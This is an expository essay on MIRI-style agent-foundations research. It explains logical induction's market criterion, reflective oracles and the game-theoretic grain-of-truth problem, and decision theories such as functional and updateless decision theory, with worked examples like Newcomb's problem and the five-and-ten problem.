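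*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why a logical inductor values shares across plausible worlds instead of paying out only when a proof turns up. A market that paid only on proof would be a market in whether claims are provable, and arithmetic leaves some claims neither proved nor refuted. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process includes "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader has made money even though nobody will ever prove either claim. A logical inductor's prices therefore have to be consistent with each other even for claims that nobody can prove or refute.

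### Selling sevens at 15 cents

Let φₙ be the claim that the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7. Assume that a tenth of these claims are true, and that no efficient trader can pick out in advance a subset in which the fraction of true claims is higher or lower.

Suppose the market offers φₙ at 15 cents on each day n. A trader sells one share, waits until the deductive process settles that claim, and then sells a share in the current φₙ. Each sale brings in 15 cents, and the trader owes a dollar on one sale in ten. Over a thousand sales it takes in $150, pays out about $100 and keeps about $50.

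The trader never has more than one unsettled share, so it has at most 85 cents at stake at a time. An early run of sevens could put it behind, but the proportion of sevens among the digits it bets on settles at a tenth, so its net loss stays bounded and its gains can grow indefinitely. It can obey the continuity rule by selling nothing at 12 cents, a whole share at 14 cents, and a fraction of a share at prices in between.

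This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep charging 15 cents. If the price kept returning to 5 cents, another trader would profit by buying. The same argument works for any gap from 10 cents, however small, so Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.10.

The example also suggests how long this could take. If a proof about the 10^n-th digit is about 10^n characters long, the trader cannot settle the share it sold on day 1 until about day 10. Its second sale, on day 10, stays open until about day 10^10, and its third until about day 10^(10^10). At an average gain of five cents per sale, it needs about twenty sales to make its first dollar. A cleverer trader could profit faster, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they designed the traders in their proof sketches for ease of proof, not efficiency.

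### How the algorithm finds the prices

The criterion could have been impossible to satisfy, because there are infinitely many efficient traders and they react to the same prices that are supposed to keep them from getting rich. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm satisfies it by merging all the traders into one and then setting prices at which that trader can't get rich.

To list the efficient traders, the algorithm pairs every program with every time limit and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Because some traders would risk unlimited losses, the algorithm copies each one with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any order that could take a copy past its budget in a plausible world. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and the merged trader places the weighted sum of all the copies' orders. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so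 the merged trader can't lose more than that. If any trader exploits the market, one of its copies does too, and the merged trader's gain is also unlimited because it receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gain. So if the merged trader can't exploit the market's prices, no efficient trader can.

To find those prices, we can adjust any price list by raising the price of each claim by the number of shares the merged trader would buy at the listed prices, or lowering it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. The adjusted list varies continuously with the original because the trader's orders do, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the adjustment leaves some price list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only claims that already cost $1 and sells only claims that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm searches by brute force for fractions close enough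 to these prices that the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its total gain never exceeds a dollar, so it does not exploit the market.

Without the continuity rule there might be no such prices. For example, suppose a claim is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought the claim below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would profit at every price.

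### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of their seventeen desiderata, computability and resistance to exploitation. They proved that versions of ten others follow. Many of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, if the price of a claim kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so the price of each claim must converge.

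The limiting prices, P∞, form a consistent set of probabilities. Theorems get probability 1, claims that arithmetic refutes get 0, and if φ and ψ exclude each other, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ). A claim that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes gets a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Demski's 2012 algorithm was already consistent in the limit, so the main appeal of logical induction is what the paper calls timely learning. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability assigned to φₙ on day n, approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and the only way to prove it for a given input is to run the program, which might take centuries. A logical inductor learns the pattern and, from some point on, assigns a probability near 1 by day n that the output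 for input n will be 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas would start to trust new ones that he couldn't yet check.

The inductor also learns to give the three possible outputs probabilities that add up to about 1. *Inductive Coherence* dealt with this kind of pattern but couldn't handle the kind in the π example, whereas the new criterion covers both.

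Calibration also follows. Let φₙ be a sequence of claims that can each be proved or disproved in arithmetic, with Pₙ(φₙ) near 80% on infinitely many days. If the proportion of true claims on those days converges, its limit is near 80%. If the sequence repeats claims in ever longer runs, the proportion may never converge, but it keeps returning to near 80%.

The theorems about self-trust bear on the problem of the ledger. Program A could not prove that whatever its successor proved was true, but a logical inductor has a weaker kind of trust in its own later prices. Its probability today for φ, conditional on the price of φ being above 95 cents on a certain later day, is in the long run at least about 95%. Self-reference doesn't lead to a contradiction here. If a claim is that its own price on day n will be below 80 cents, its price that day approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no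 efficient trader can tell which side of 80 it will fall on.

A logical inductor also learns to expect that a search of any particular length will find no contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, though it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent. These theorems are about trusting later beliefs, but an agent deciding whether to approve a successor needs to know what the successor will do.

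### What the theorems leave open

Nearly all of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after changes to its prices on any finite number of days, such as setting every price on day 23 to zero. The theorem about frequencies therefore doesn't imply that φ₁₀₀ costs 10 cents on day 100, or on any other specific day. The theorem is about the whole sequence of remote digits, rather than the single digit in the original question.

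No program can compute, for every claim, how long to wait for the price to approach a dollar if the claim is a theorem. Suppose a program could take any claim and any threshold below a dollar, such as 99 or 99.9 cents, and compute a deadline after which the price would stay above that threshold if the claim were a theorem. It could then be used to decide whether arithmetic proves a given claim, by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day when the price was not above a threshold whose deadline had passed. One search would always succeed, because a theorem has a proof and the price of an unprovable claim ends up below a dollar. But no program can decide in general what arithmetic proves.

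"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm's running time "abysmal". A better design might run faster, but it still couldn't be as fast as the traders it has to withstand. If an efficient trader could compute the day's prices itself, it could bet on the claim "this claim's price today is below 50 cents", buying if the price is below 50 cents and selling otherwise. It would gain at least 50 cents every time.

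Logical induction also has no account of action, including the choice of what to think about. Someone who cares about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct the algorithm to concentrate on it. A deterministic agent also has to work out what would follow from an output that its program does not give. A logical inductor may assign sensible probabilities to those consequences before it learns the true output. Garrabrant and colleagues couldn't prove that it does, because the probability of a false claim goes to zero and the probabilities conditional on it may then be unreasonable.

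### Later work

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses the missing account of choice. Its agents face a series of decisions, which can include bets on remote digits of π, and can't do all the relevant computations before choosing. Programs output recommended actions and promised rewards. A rational agent, in this theory, tests each efficient program infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations earn the promised rewards. The theory therefore covers action, but only for agents that can make many decisions and learn from the results.

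*Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, introduces logical induction while discussing programs that cooperate with each other. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A program like this cannot use strong evidence that falls short of a proof, and the guide presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities in such cases.

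Other researchers want to estimate mathematical quantities from arguments that fall short of proof, which is the subject of *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). Such an argument might presume that two quantities are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. The paper contrasts this approach with logical induction, which gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far. A logical inductor arrives at 10% because traders who bet on other prices lost money. It doesn't need to contain any argument about why π's digits should behave that way, so a good track record may not satisfy someone who wants to know why an estimate is reasonable.

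### Whether it was the right criterion

Defenders of MIRI's approach can point to logical induction as a case where research made a vague problem exact. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. Outside reviewers had doubted the desiderata in the two earlier papers, but the foundation Open Philanthropy later cited logical induction when it made a grant to MIRI. In its announcement, MIRI described the algorithm as "theoretical rather than practical" and presented it as a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory of prediction for uncertainty about mathematics.

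However, the problem was only stated exactly when it was solved. In 2014, nobody could have given a mathematician the criterion and asked for an algorithm that satisfies it. The proof that an algorithm satisfies the criterion therefore can't show that the criterion was the right one.

The best evidence for the logical induction criterion is how many desirable properties follow from it. Good, Savage, Hacking and others had asked for many of these properties long before, for their own reasons, so MIRI's researchers didn't invent them to suit their algorithm. The researchers also listed five properties that their algorithm lacks or may lack. But it is less surprising that ten properties follow from one condition when violating any of them would let some efficient trader make money. The criterion also does little to rule out faults that such traders can't exploit, such as holding absurd beliefs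 for the first billion days.

The criterion in *Logical Induction* has weaker support than Turing's definition of computation, which agreed with Church's. No comparable agreement supports the criterion, and it changes with the choice of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time traders partly because they were mathematically convenient. Traders limited to linear time would give a weaker criterion, and the same method would still produce prices that satisfied it. Their result is perhaps better described as a way of constructing criteria than as the single correct standard for a limited reasoner.

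They called the result a partial solution, as does *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of it, and they argued only that the criterion captures a portion of good reasoning. The result still goes a long way toward answering the complaint that nobody could tell what progress would look like. Before 2016 the field had a list of desired properties, some of them incompatible, and the result gave it a definition that others could use to prove things.

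"Logical Induction" left open which of the incompatible goals to give up. Even if a logical inductor confirms a general claim in case after case forever, it never approaches certainty about the claim unless the claim is provable in arithmetic. Gaifman and Hutter wanted a reasoner that would approach certainty in such cases, and someone who cares most about learning general laws could reasonably prefer to give up computability, as Solomonoff did.

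## Reflective oracles and agents that reason about each other

Before MIRI existed, economists were already asking how rational agents could learn to predict each other. Suppose two people play the same game every day, forever. Neither knows the other's strategy, but each has beliefs about it, updates them after every round, and plays whatever looks best given those beliefs. It isn't obvious that they will reach the outcome game theorists would like, a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. The difficulty is that each is learning about someone whose behaviour keeps changing in response to their own.

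Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave conditions under which players learn to predict each other accurately in the long run, and their play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The players must know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. Their beliefs must also contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the other players actually use.

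Players learn much as Solomonoff's predictor does. If a player gives the true strategy a prior probability of one in a million, the probability they assign to any sequence of moves is at least a millionth of the true probability. A rival hypothesis that keeps predicting worse than the truth loses weight until it no longer matters. Players who predict each other well and respond optimally to their predictions are then close to equilibrium, almost by definition.

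Kalai and Lehrer did not show that rational players could generally have such beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that includes a best response for a player who is uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using.

### Why the best response usually falls outside

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a small example of a class of strategies that contains the best response for a player who believes the opponent is using one of them. For each time t, the class contains the strategy "cooperate until time t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". It also contains the strategy that never defects first. The player does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting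 forever.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that this is fragile. If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the class no longer contains the best response.

The problem is worse in matching pennies, where players A and B each show one side of a coin, and A wins if the sides match while B wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal chances. Suppose each player cares only about the current round and believes that the other is flipping a coin of unknown bias. If B has shown heads 52 times in 100 rounds, A will think heads slightly more likely next time and will show heads for certain to match it. B reasons in the same way about A. Each player therefore picks a definite side in nearly every round instead of flipping a coin, and neither considers the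 strategy the other is actually using. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use an example like this to explain why the condition is so hard to meet.

A bigger class doesn't obviously help. If it contains every computable strategy, the best response to a mixture of them is not computable, which is why the worlds AIXI considers don't include one with a second AIXI in it. Time limits don't remove the difficulty. The essay *Attacking the grain of truth problem* observes that an agent that considers every environment up to some level of complexity must itself be more complex than that, so two equally powerful agents seem unable to understand each other. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy positive probability. At the other extreme, one can pick a Nash equilibrium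 and let each player's class contain only the equilibrium strategy. This meets the condition but leaves the players with nothing to learn.

Economists also proved impossibility theorems. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense, each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to a larger class of games and a more general condition.

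Foster and Young's theorem applies whatever the players believe and however they learn. Each player's payoffs include a small random amount that only that player knows. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if the two sides have exactly equal expected value. Suppose B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if B's payoffs satisfy one exact equation, and randomly drawn real numbers have no chance of doing so. The same holds for every forecast B could have made from the history so far. So both players choose definite sides, and at least one of them must have predicted badly.

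Hutter included the grain of truth problem in a 2009 list, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*. The list opens with a remark by the mathematician Richard Bellman that turning a verbal problem into a precise statement can be "itself a problem of major difficulty". Kalai and Lehrer had already done most of the work of making the grain of truth problem precise.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

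MIRI researchers Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) took a different approach in *Reflective Oracles*. They objected that game theory starts from a list of players, although real-world players are physical objects, just as rocks and clouds are. They wanted a theory in which an agent reasons about its whole environment and treats other agents as ordinary parts of it.

The obvious way to model agents that reason about each other is as computer programs that can read each other's code. But if two such programs, A and B, play matching pennies and each tries to predict the other by running it, A simulates B simulating A, and neither ever finishes. The economist Ken Binmore made a similar point in 1987. A device that could tell whether any ordinary program halts wouldn't solve this problem, because it can't in general predict programs that use the device.

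A reflective oracle is a device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. A query consists of a program M, which may flip coins and call the oracle O, and a fraction p. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that are sure to halt and output 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, then O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, then O answers 0.
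- If the probability is exactly p, then O may answer either way, and may choose at random.

The obvious threat is a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let L be the program that queries O on whether L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if O answers 1, and 1 if O answers 0. Call the probability that O answers 1 q, so L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is more than 1/2, L outputs 1 less than half the time, so O must always answer 0, and q would have to be 0. If q is less than 1/2, L outputs 1 more than half the time, so O must always answer 1, and q would have to be 1. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because L then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case in which O may answer at random.

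The randomness hides very little information. O always returns yes when asked whether L outputs 1 with probability above 0.4, and always returns no when asked the same about 0.6. By narrowing the range with such queries, a program can find any other program's output probabilities to any precision, though it may never determine that a probability is exactly 1/2.

### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle can easily handle one contradictory program, but it has to give consistent answers about infinitely many programs that may all refer to each other. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that this is possible, and Garrabrant and colleagues later did the same for the prices of a logical inductor.

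Imagine an infinite table of guesses. It has an entry for every query, giving the probability that the oracle answers 1, and an entry for every program, giving the probability that the program outputs 1. We can revise any such table as follows:

1. For a query about M and p, compare M's entry with p. If M's entry is higher, the query's new entry is 1, and if it is lower, the new entry is 0. If they are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
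2. For a program, look only at its first step, and treat what remains to be run afterwards as a program with an entry of its own. After an ordinary step, copy that entry. After a coin flip, average the entries for the two outcomes. After a call to the oracle, average them using the query's entry as the weight. If the program halts, enter its output.

If a table is one of its own permitted revisions, its entries for queries describe a reflective oracle. Such a table exists by an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that allow a range of results. The theorem requires each table's permitted revisions to form a set without gaps, and to vary in a suitably continuous way as the table changes. The oracle must be able to randomise to meet the first requirement. If it could only answer 0 or 1 at the threshold, there would be a gap between the two, and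 the program L would have no consistent entry.

### From oracles to equilibria

John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that equilibria exist, so perhaps it is not surprising that the oracle produces them. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u(0) and u(1) between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. It asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. E runs a model of the world that may contain other agents, but each of those only calls the oracle and stops, so nothing loops forever.

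In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads. The first player wants the coins to match and shows heads with probability a, while the second wants them to differ and shows heads with probability b. E outputs 1 with probability b for the first player and 1 − a for the second. If b were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and b would be 0, contradicting the assumption. Every other case except a = b = 1/2 fails in the same way. Neither player prefers to randomise, but both do because the oracle does.

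Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game comes from some reflective oracle. For example, if two drivers must choose a side of the road, both choose the left under one oracle and the right under another. These games are one-shot, though, and the agents have nothing to learn about each other's strategies.

### A class that contains its own best responses

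Leike and colleagues used the oracle to address the learning problem. They listed every program that may flip coins and call a fixed reflective oracle, and treated each one as a possible environment, which can contain other agents. Some programs never produce an output, and the oracle's answers fill in the missing probability. An agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture of all these environments. A program that calls the oracle can compute predictions at least as good as the mixture's, up to a constant factor, so that program is on the list too.

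A program with the oracle can also carry out the best response. It can estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes, but no amount of precision will reveal that two actions are exactly tied, so a program that waited for a clear winner would never act in a tie. The agent can instead query the oracle about which action is better and follow the answer, even if it is random. The class contains all computable environments as well as environments with other agents of the same kind, so an agent can now model its equals.

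Leike and colleagues also proved that one such oracle is computable in the limit. That is, a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when a guess has become accurate. At stage k, the program guesses answers to the first k queries in steps of 2^(−k), runs the programs in those queries for k steps, and checks the guesses against the rules. If it can't extend its guesses consistently to the next stage, it backtracks. There are only finitely many options at each stage, so the guesses there eventually stop changing. By contrast, AIXI is not computable in the limit.

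In an unknown environment, a Bayesian agent may never learn to act well, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give the example of two agents who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first agent wins when the pennies match, which happens two-thirds of the time, but it could win every round by always showing heads. The second could win every round by showing the opposite of the first. Neither tries anything else, because each began almost certain that any deviation would end its rewards forever. Nothing in their experience contradicts this, so they never reach an equilibrium.

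For unknown environments, Leike and colleagues used Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again, which makes it explore. If all the agents do this, then for any ε, the probability that each is within ε of its best response approaches 1. The result doesn't cover situations that the agents never encounter, where they may still respond badly because they have no way to learn about them. The proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

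### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

The 2016 paper also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied directly to Bayesian agents in a known repeated game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, reported that the 2016 paper had not formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly. It had not constructed the required class of strategies, and it had wrongly claimed that all the players must know the others to be Bayesian. Leike and Taylor co-authored both papers.

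The 2025 paper supplies the missing construction, a strategy ζ that is itself in the class. For every strategy π in the class, there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives any sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player who expects opponents to act like ζ therefore has a grain of truth whichever strategy in the class the opponents use. If all players respond optimally to this belief, their responses are also in the class, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the present round end up randomising about evenly.

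Wyeth and colleagues also explain how this avoids the impossibility theorems. One of Nachbar's conditions is that, for any randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomised strategy makes with at least some fixed probability. The oracle's class violates this condition because it contains a strategy that, at step t, consults the oracle about the t-th program and does the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic program on the list therefore fails to imitate that strategy at some step.

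Their answer to Foster and Young is that the class is countable, so payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has some freedom in how it fills in missing probabilities, enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. This is a legitimate way to avoid the theorem, but it relies heavily on the oracle. Foster and Young argued that real players would have no reason to be exactly indifferent, whereas these players are indifferent because the oracle they all share fills in probabilities that make their options equal.

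*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows, without using an oracle, that rational players can learn optimal play in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Convergence to equilibrium requires only this, not the ability to learn every possible kind of play.

Other recent work uses the oracle for agents that predict themselves. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI, predicts its own future moves instead of planning them, and uses the prediction to choose its next action. The theory requires the agent's own strategy to be among those it considers possible, which is a grain of truth problem with a single player. Wyeth and colleagues solved this problem with reflective oracles, but the proof that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI still depends on a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold.

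Self-AIXI models itself, but not as part of its environment, so in that respect it is still the detached agent that MIRI set out to replace. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of embedded agents that learn alongside each other, and solves the grain of truth problem for them both with reflective oracles and with a new variant, the reflective universal inductor.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) returns to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to study when AI agents that reason about each other will settle into an equilibrium. The agents try to infer an opponent's strategy for the whole repeated game, rather than a fixed tendency to pick certain moves. Their beliefs can keep changing forever, as long as almost no probability remains on hypotheses that would call for a different plan. The argument requires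 the agents to predict accurately, which Kalai and Lehrer's approach ensures by assuming a suitable grain of truth, which the oracle papers tried to construct.

### How much the ready-made problem helped

Of the cases so far, this comes closest to being well posed in advance. Kalai and Lehrer had stated the condition and proved what would follow from it, so anyone who found a suitable class could use their theorem. The impossibility results were also useful, because any proposed solution had to violate at least one of their assumptions, and readers could check which. The problem was stated exactly enough that the 2016 solution could be found incomplete nine years later, whereas it is hard to imagine a similar correction to a proposed "satisfactory set of prior probabilities over logical sentences".

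Still, the statement was not fully exact. A class that contains only a Nash equilibrium meets the formal condition, but everyone agreed that this didn't count. They wanted a "reasonably large" class, which nobody had defined. The missing definition mattered little in the end, because a class containing every computable strategy is large by anyone's standards.

Fallenstein and colleagues invented reflective oracles, the idea that solved the economists' grain of truth problem, while working on MIRI's own, much vaguer question of how agents could be an ordinary part of the world. Their 2015 paper doesn't discuss the grain of truth problem. A defender of the programme can fairly say that economists had been stuck for more than twenty years and that the missing concept came from people who were still trying to work out what to ask. A critic can reply that the concept proved useful on a problem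 that someone else had made precise. Both seem right to me, and they suggest that vague questions are a reasonable source of ideas if a sharper problem is available to test those ideas on.

The formal result matches the original questions less well. Economists wanted to know why players who initially know nothing of each other's plans would arrive at an equilibrium. In these theorems, they do so because they all consult the same oracle, which is one of a great many reflective oracles. *Attacking the grain of truth problem* criticizes this as cheating, because the oracle selects an equilibrium for every possible game in advance. In the driving example, the oracle fixes the side of the road before the drivers meet. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the shared oracle is critical to their results and hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the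 parts of a single mind.

MIRI wanted to understand agents smaller than the world they live in, but no real agent can consult a reflective oracle. *Attacking the grain of truth problem* treats this as the least serious objection, since someone may well find bounded versions. But like reflective oracles themselves, bounded versions would probably not be unique, and agents that used different ones might not understand each other. The essay's most serious objection is that an agent should be able to cope with anything more complex than itself, such as the weather, and it isn't clear that the oracle helps with anything except other agents. The essay proposes letting agents use models that predict only some features of the world.

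Computability in the limit isn't enough for an agent that has to act now, because the agent can't tell whether its current approximation of the oracle is any good. Yet people can predict others about as clever as themselves in limited time. Wyeth and colleagues note that in a bounded mind, any chain of "she thinks that I think" must end somewhere, and they offer the reflective oracle as one possible model of how it ends. Nobody has yet found a comparably rich class of strategies for agents with fixed limits on time and memory in which the best response also stays within those limits.

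## Decision theory and the actions an agent does not take

The agents in the reflective oracle papers compare the expected utilities of their actions, so they need to know what would happen if they took each one. Those papers could assume that the agents know this, because each agent's model of the world takes the agent's action as an input. An embedded agent has no such input, and it will take only one of the actions it compares. The 2014 agenda called for a way to reason about the actions the agent does not take, but people disagreed about the right answers even in simple examples.

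### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Philosophers have argued about a related puzzle since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. You may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

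Evidential decision theory recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. If you learned you had taken only box B, you would be 99% sure it was full and would expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you learned you had taken both boxes, you would expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only box B.

Under causal decision theory, the value of an action depends only on what it causes. The predictor has left, and nothing you do now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that it is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. So under causal decision theory, taking both boxes is better whatever p is.

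A medical version makes the causal theory look better. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that a lesion in an artery causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If all smokers have the lesion and nobody else does, the evidential calculation gives $990,000 for not smoking and $11,000 for smoking, the same numbers as before. Under the evidential theory you therefore shouldn't smoke, although not smoking does nothing to prevent the cancer. Under the causal theory you should smoke, because smoking adds $1,000 whether or not you have the lesion.

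Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a theory that recommends both.

### Choosing the output of a function

In functional decision theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of the mathematical function that your decision computes. Two working calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of you has already computed the function that you are about to compute. If you imagine that function giving a different output, you must also imagine a different prediction. You therefore compare a world where you take only box B and it is probably full with one where you take both boxes and B is probably empty, and you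 take only B. The lesion doesn't compute your decision, so you imagine the same chance of cancer whether or not you smoke, and you smoke.

Functional decision theory also differs from both older theories in some cases. In a problem due to Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take you to the city only if you are going to pay her $1,000 there. Once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing, so under both older theories you should keep the money. The driver can tell that you would, so she leaves you in the desert. Someone who follows functional decision theory would pay, and so gets the ride.

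All three theories tell you to maximise your expected utility, V. They differ in what you suppose when you consider an action a:

- Evidential: E(V | Act = a). You suppose that you have learned that you do a.
- Causal: E(V | do(Act = a)). You suppose that something sets your action to a, which changes the action's effects and nothing else.
- Functional: E(V | do(F = a)), where F is the output of your decision function given what you know. You suppose that this output is a, which changes everything that depends on it, including accurate predictions.

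The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It requires a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which shows what changes when you set a variable. For the functional version, the diagram must also show what depends on mathematical facts. But a function has only one output for a given input, so supposing that F has a different output is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. A statement about what would follow from such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual.

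Yudkowsky and Soares could not say how to define an operation that supposes an arbitrary mathematical falsehood, so they assumed that the agent already has a correct diagram. Pearl had explained how to learn a causal diagram from observation and experiment, but nobody had explained how to learn the mathematical arrows. The theory's formula is exact, but nobody knows how to produce the diagram it requires. Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They considered the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

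A close relative, updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai published on LessWrong in 2009, avoids some of this difficulty by evaluating whole policies. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with a card game. Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then honestly states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it seems best, since p is then 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 every time and she loses only 25 cents.

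Before the card is drawn, an updateless agent picks the policy that does best on average. It then sticks to that policy, so it hides even a low card. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this requires the agent's earlier self to foresee every situation. An agent much smaller than its world will meet possibilities it had never thought of.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and the code of its universe, which pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

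Demski and Garrabrant show that this agent takes the $5 if it searches long enough. Let S be the statement "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0."

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it and, because 5 is greater than 0, takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
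4. So if S has a proof, S is true.

The agent's formal system can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The reasoning is valid, though it looks circular, and thinking for longer would not help the agent.

They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent needs a proof to take the $5 but not to take the $10. A fairer design would accept any proof about the two payoffs and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. If that agent looked at short proofs first, it would take the $10. But if someone rewrote the universe's code in a more complicated way without changing what it does, the genuine proof would get longer while the spurious one would hardly grow, and the agent might find the spurious one first.

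The problem remains when the agent uses probabilities. To calculate what it expects from taking the $10, an evidential agent divides by the probability that it takes the $10. If it is certain that it won't, it divides by zero. It could allow a small chance of a malfunction, but Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which this makes things worse. An agent almost always takes a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill. It takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray strikes its circuits, and then it has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. It therefore has excellent evidence that taking the $100 loses money, so it keeps taking the $1.

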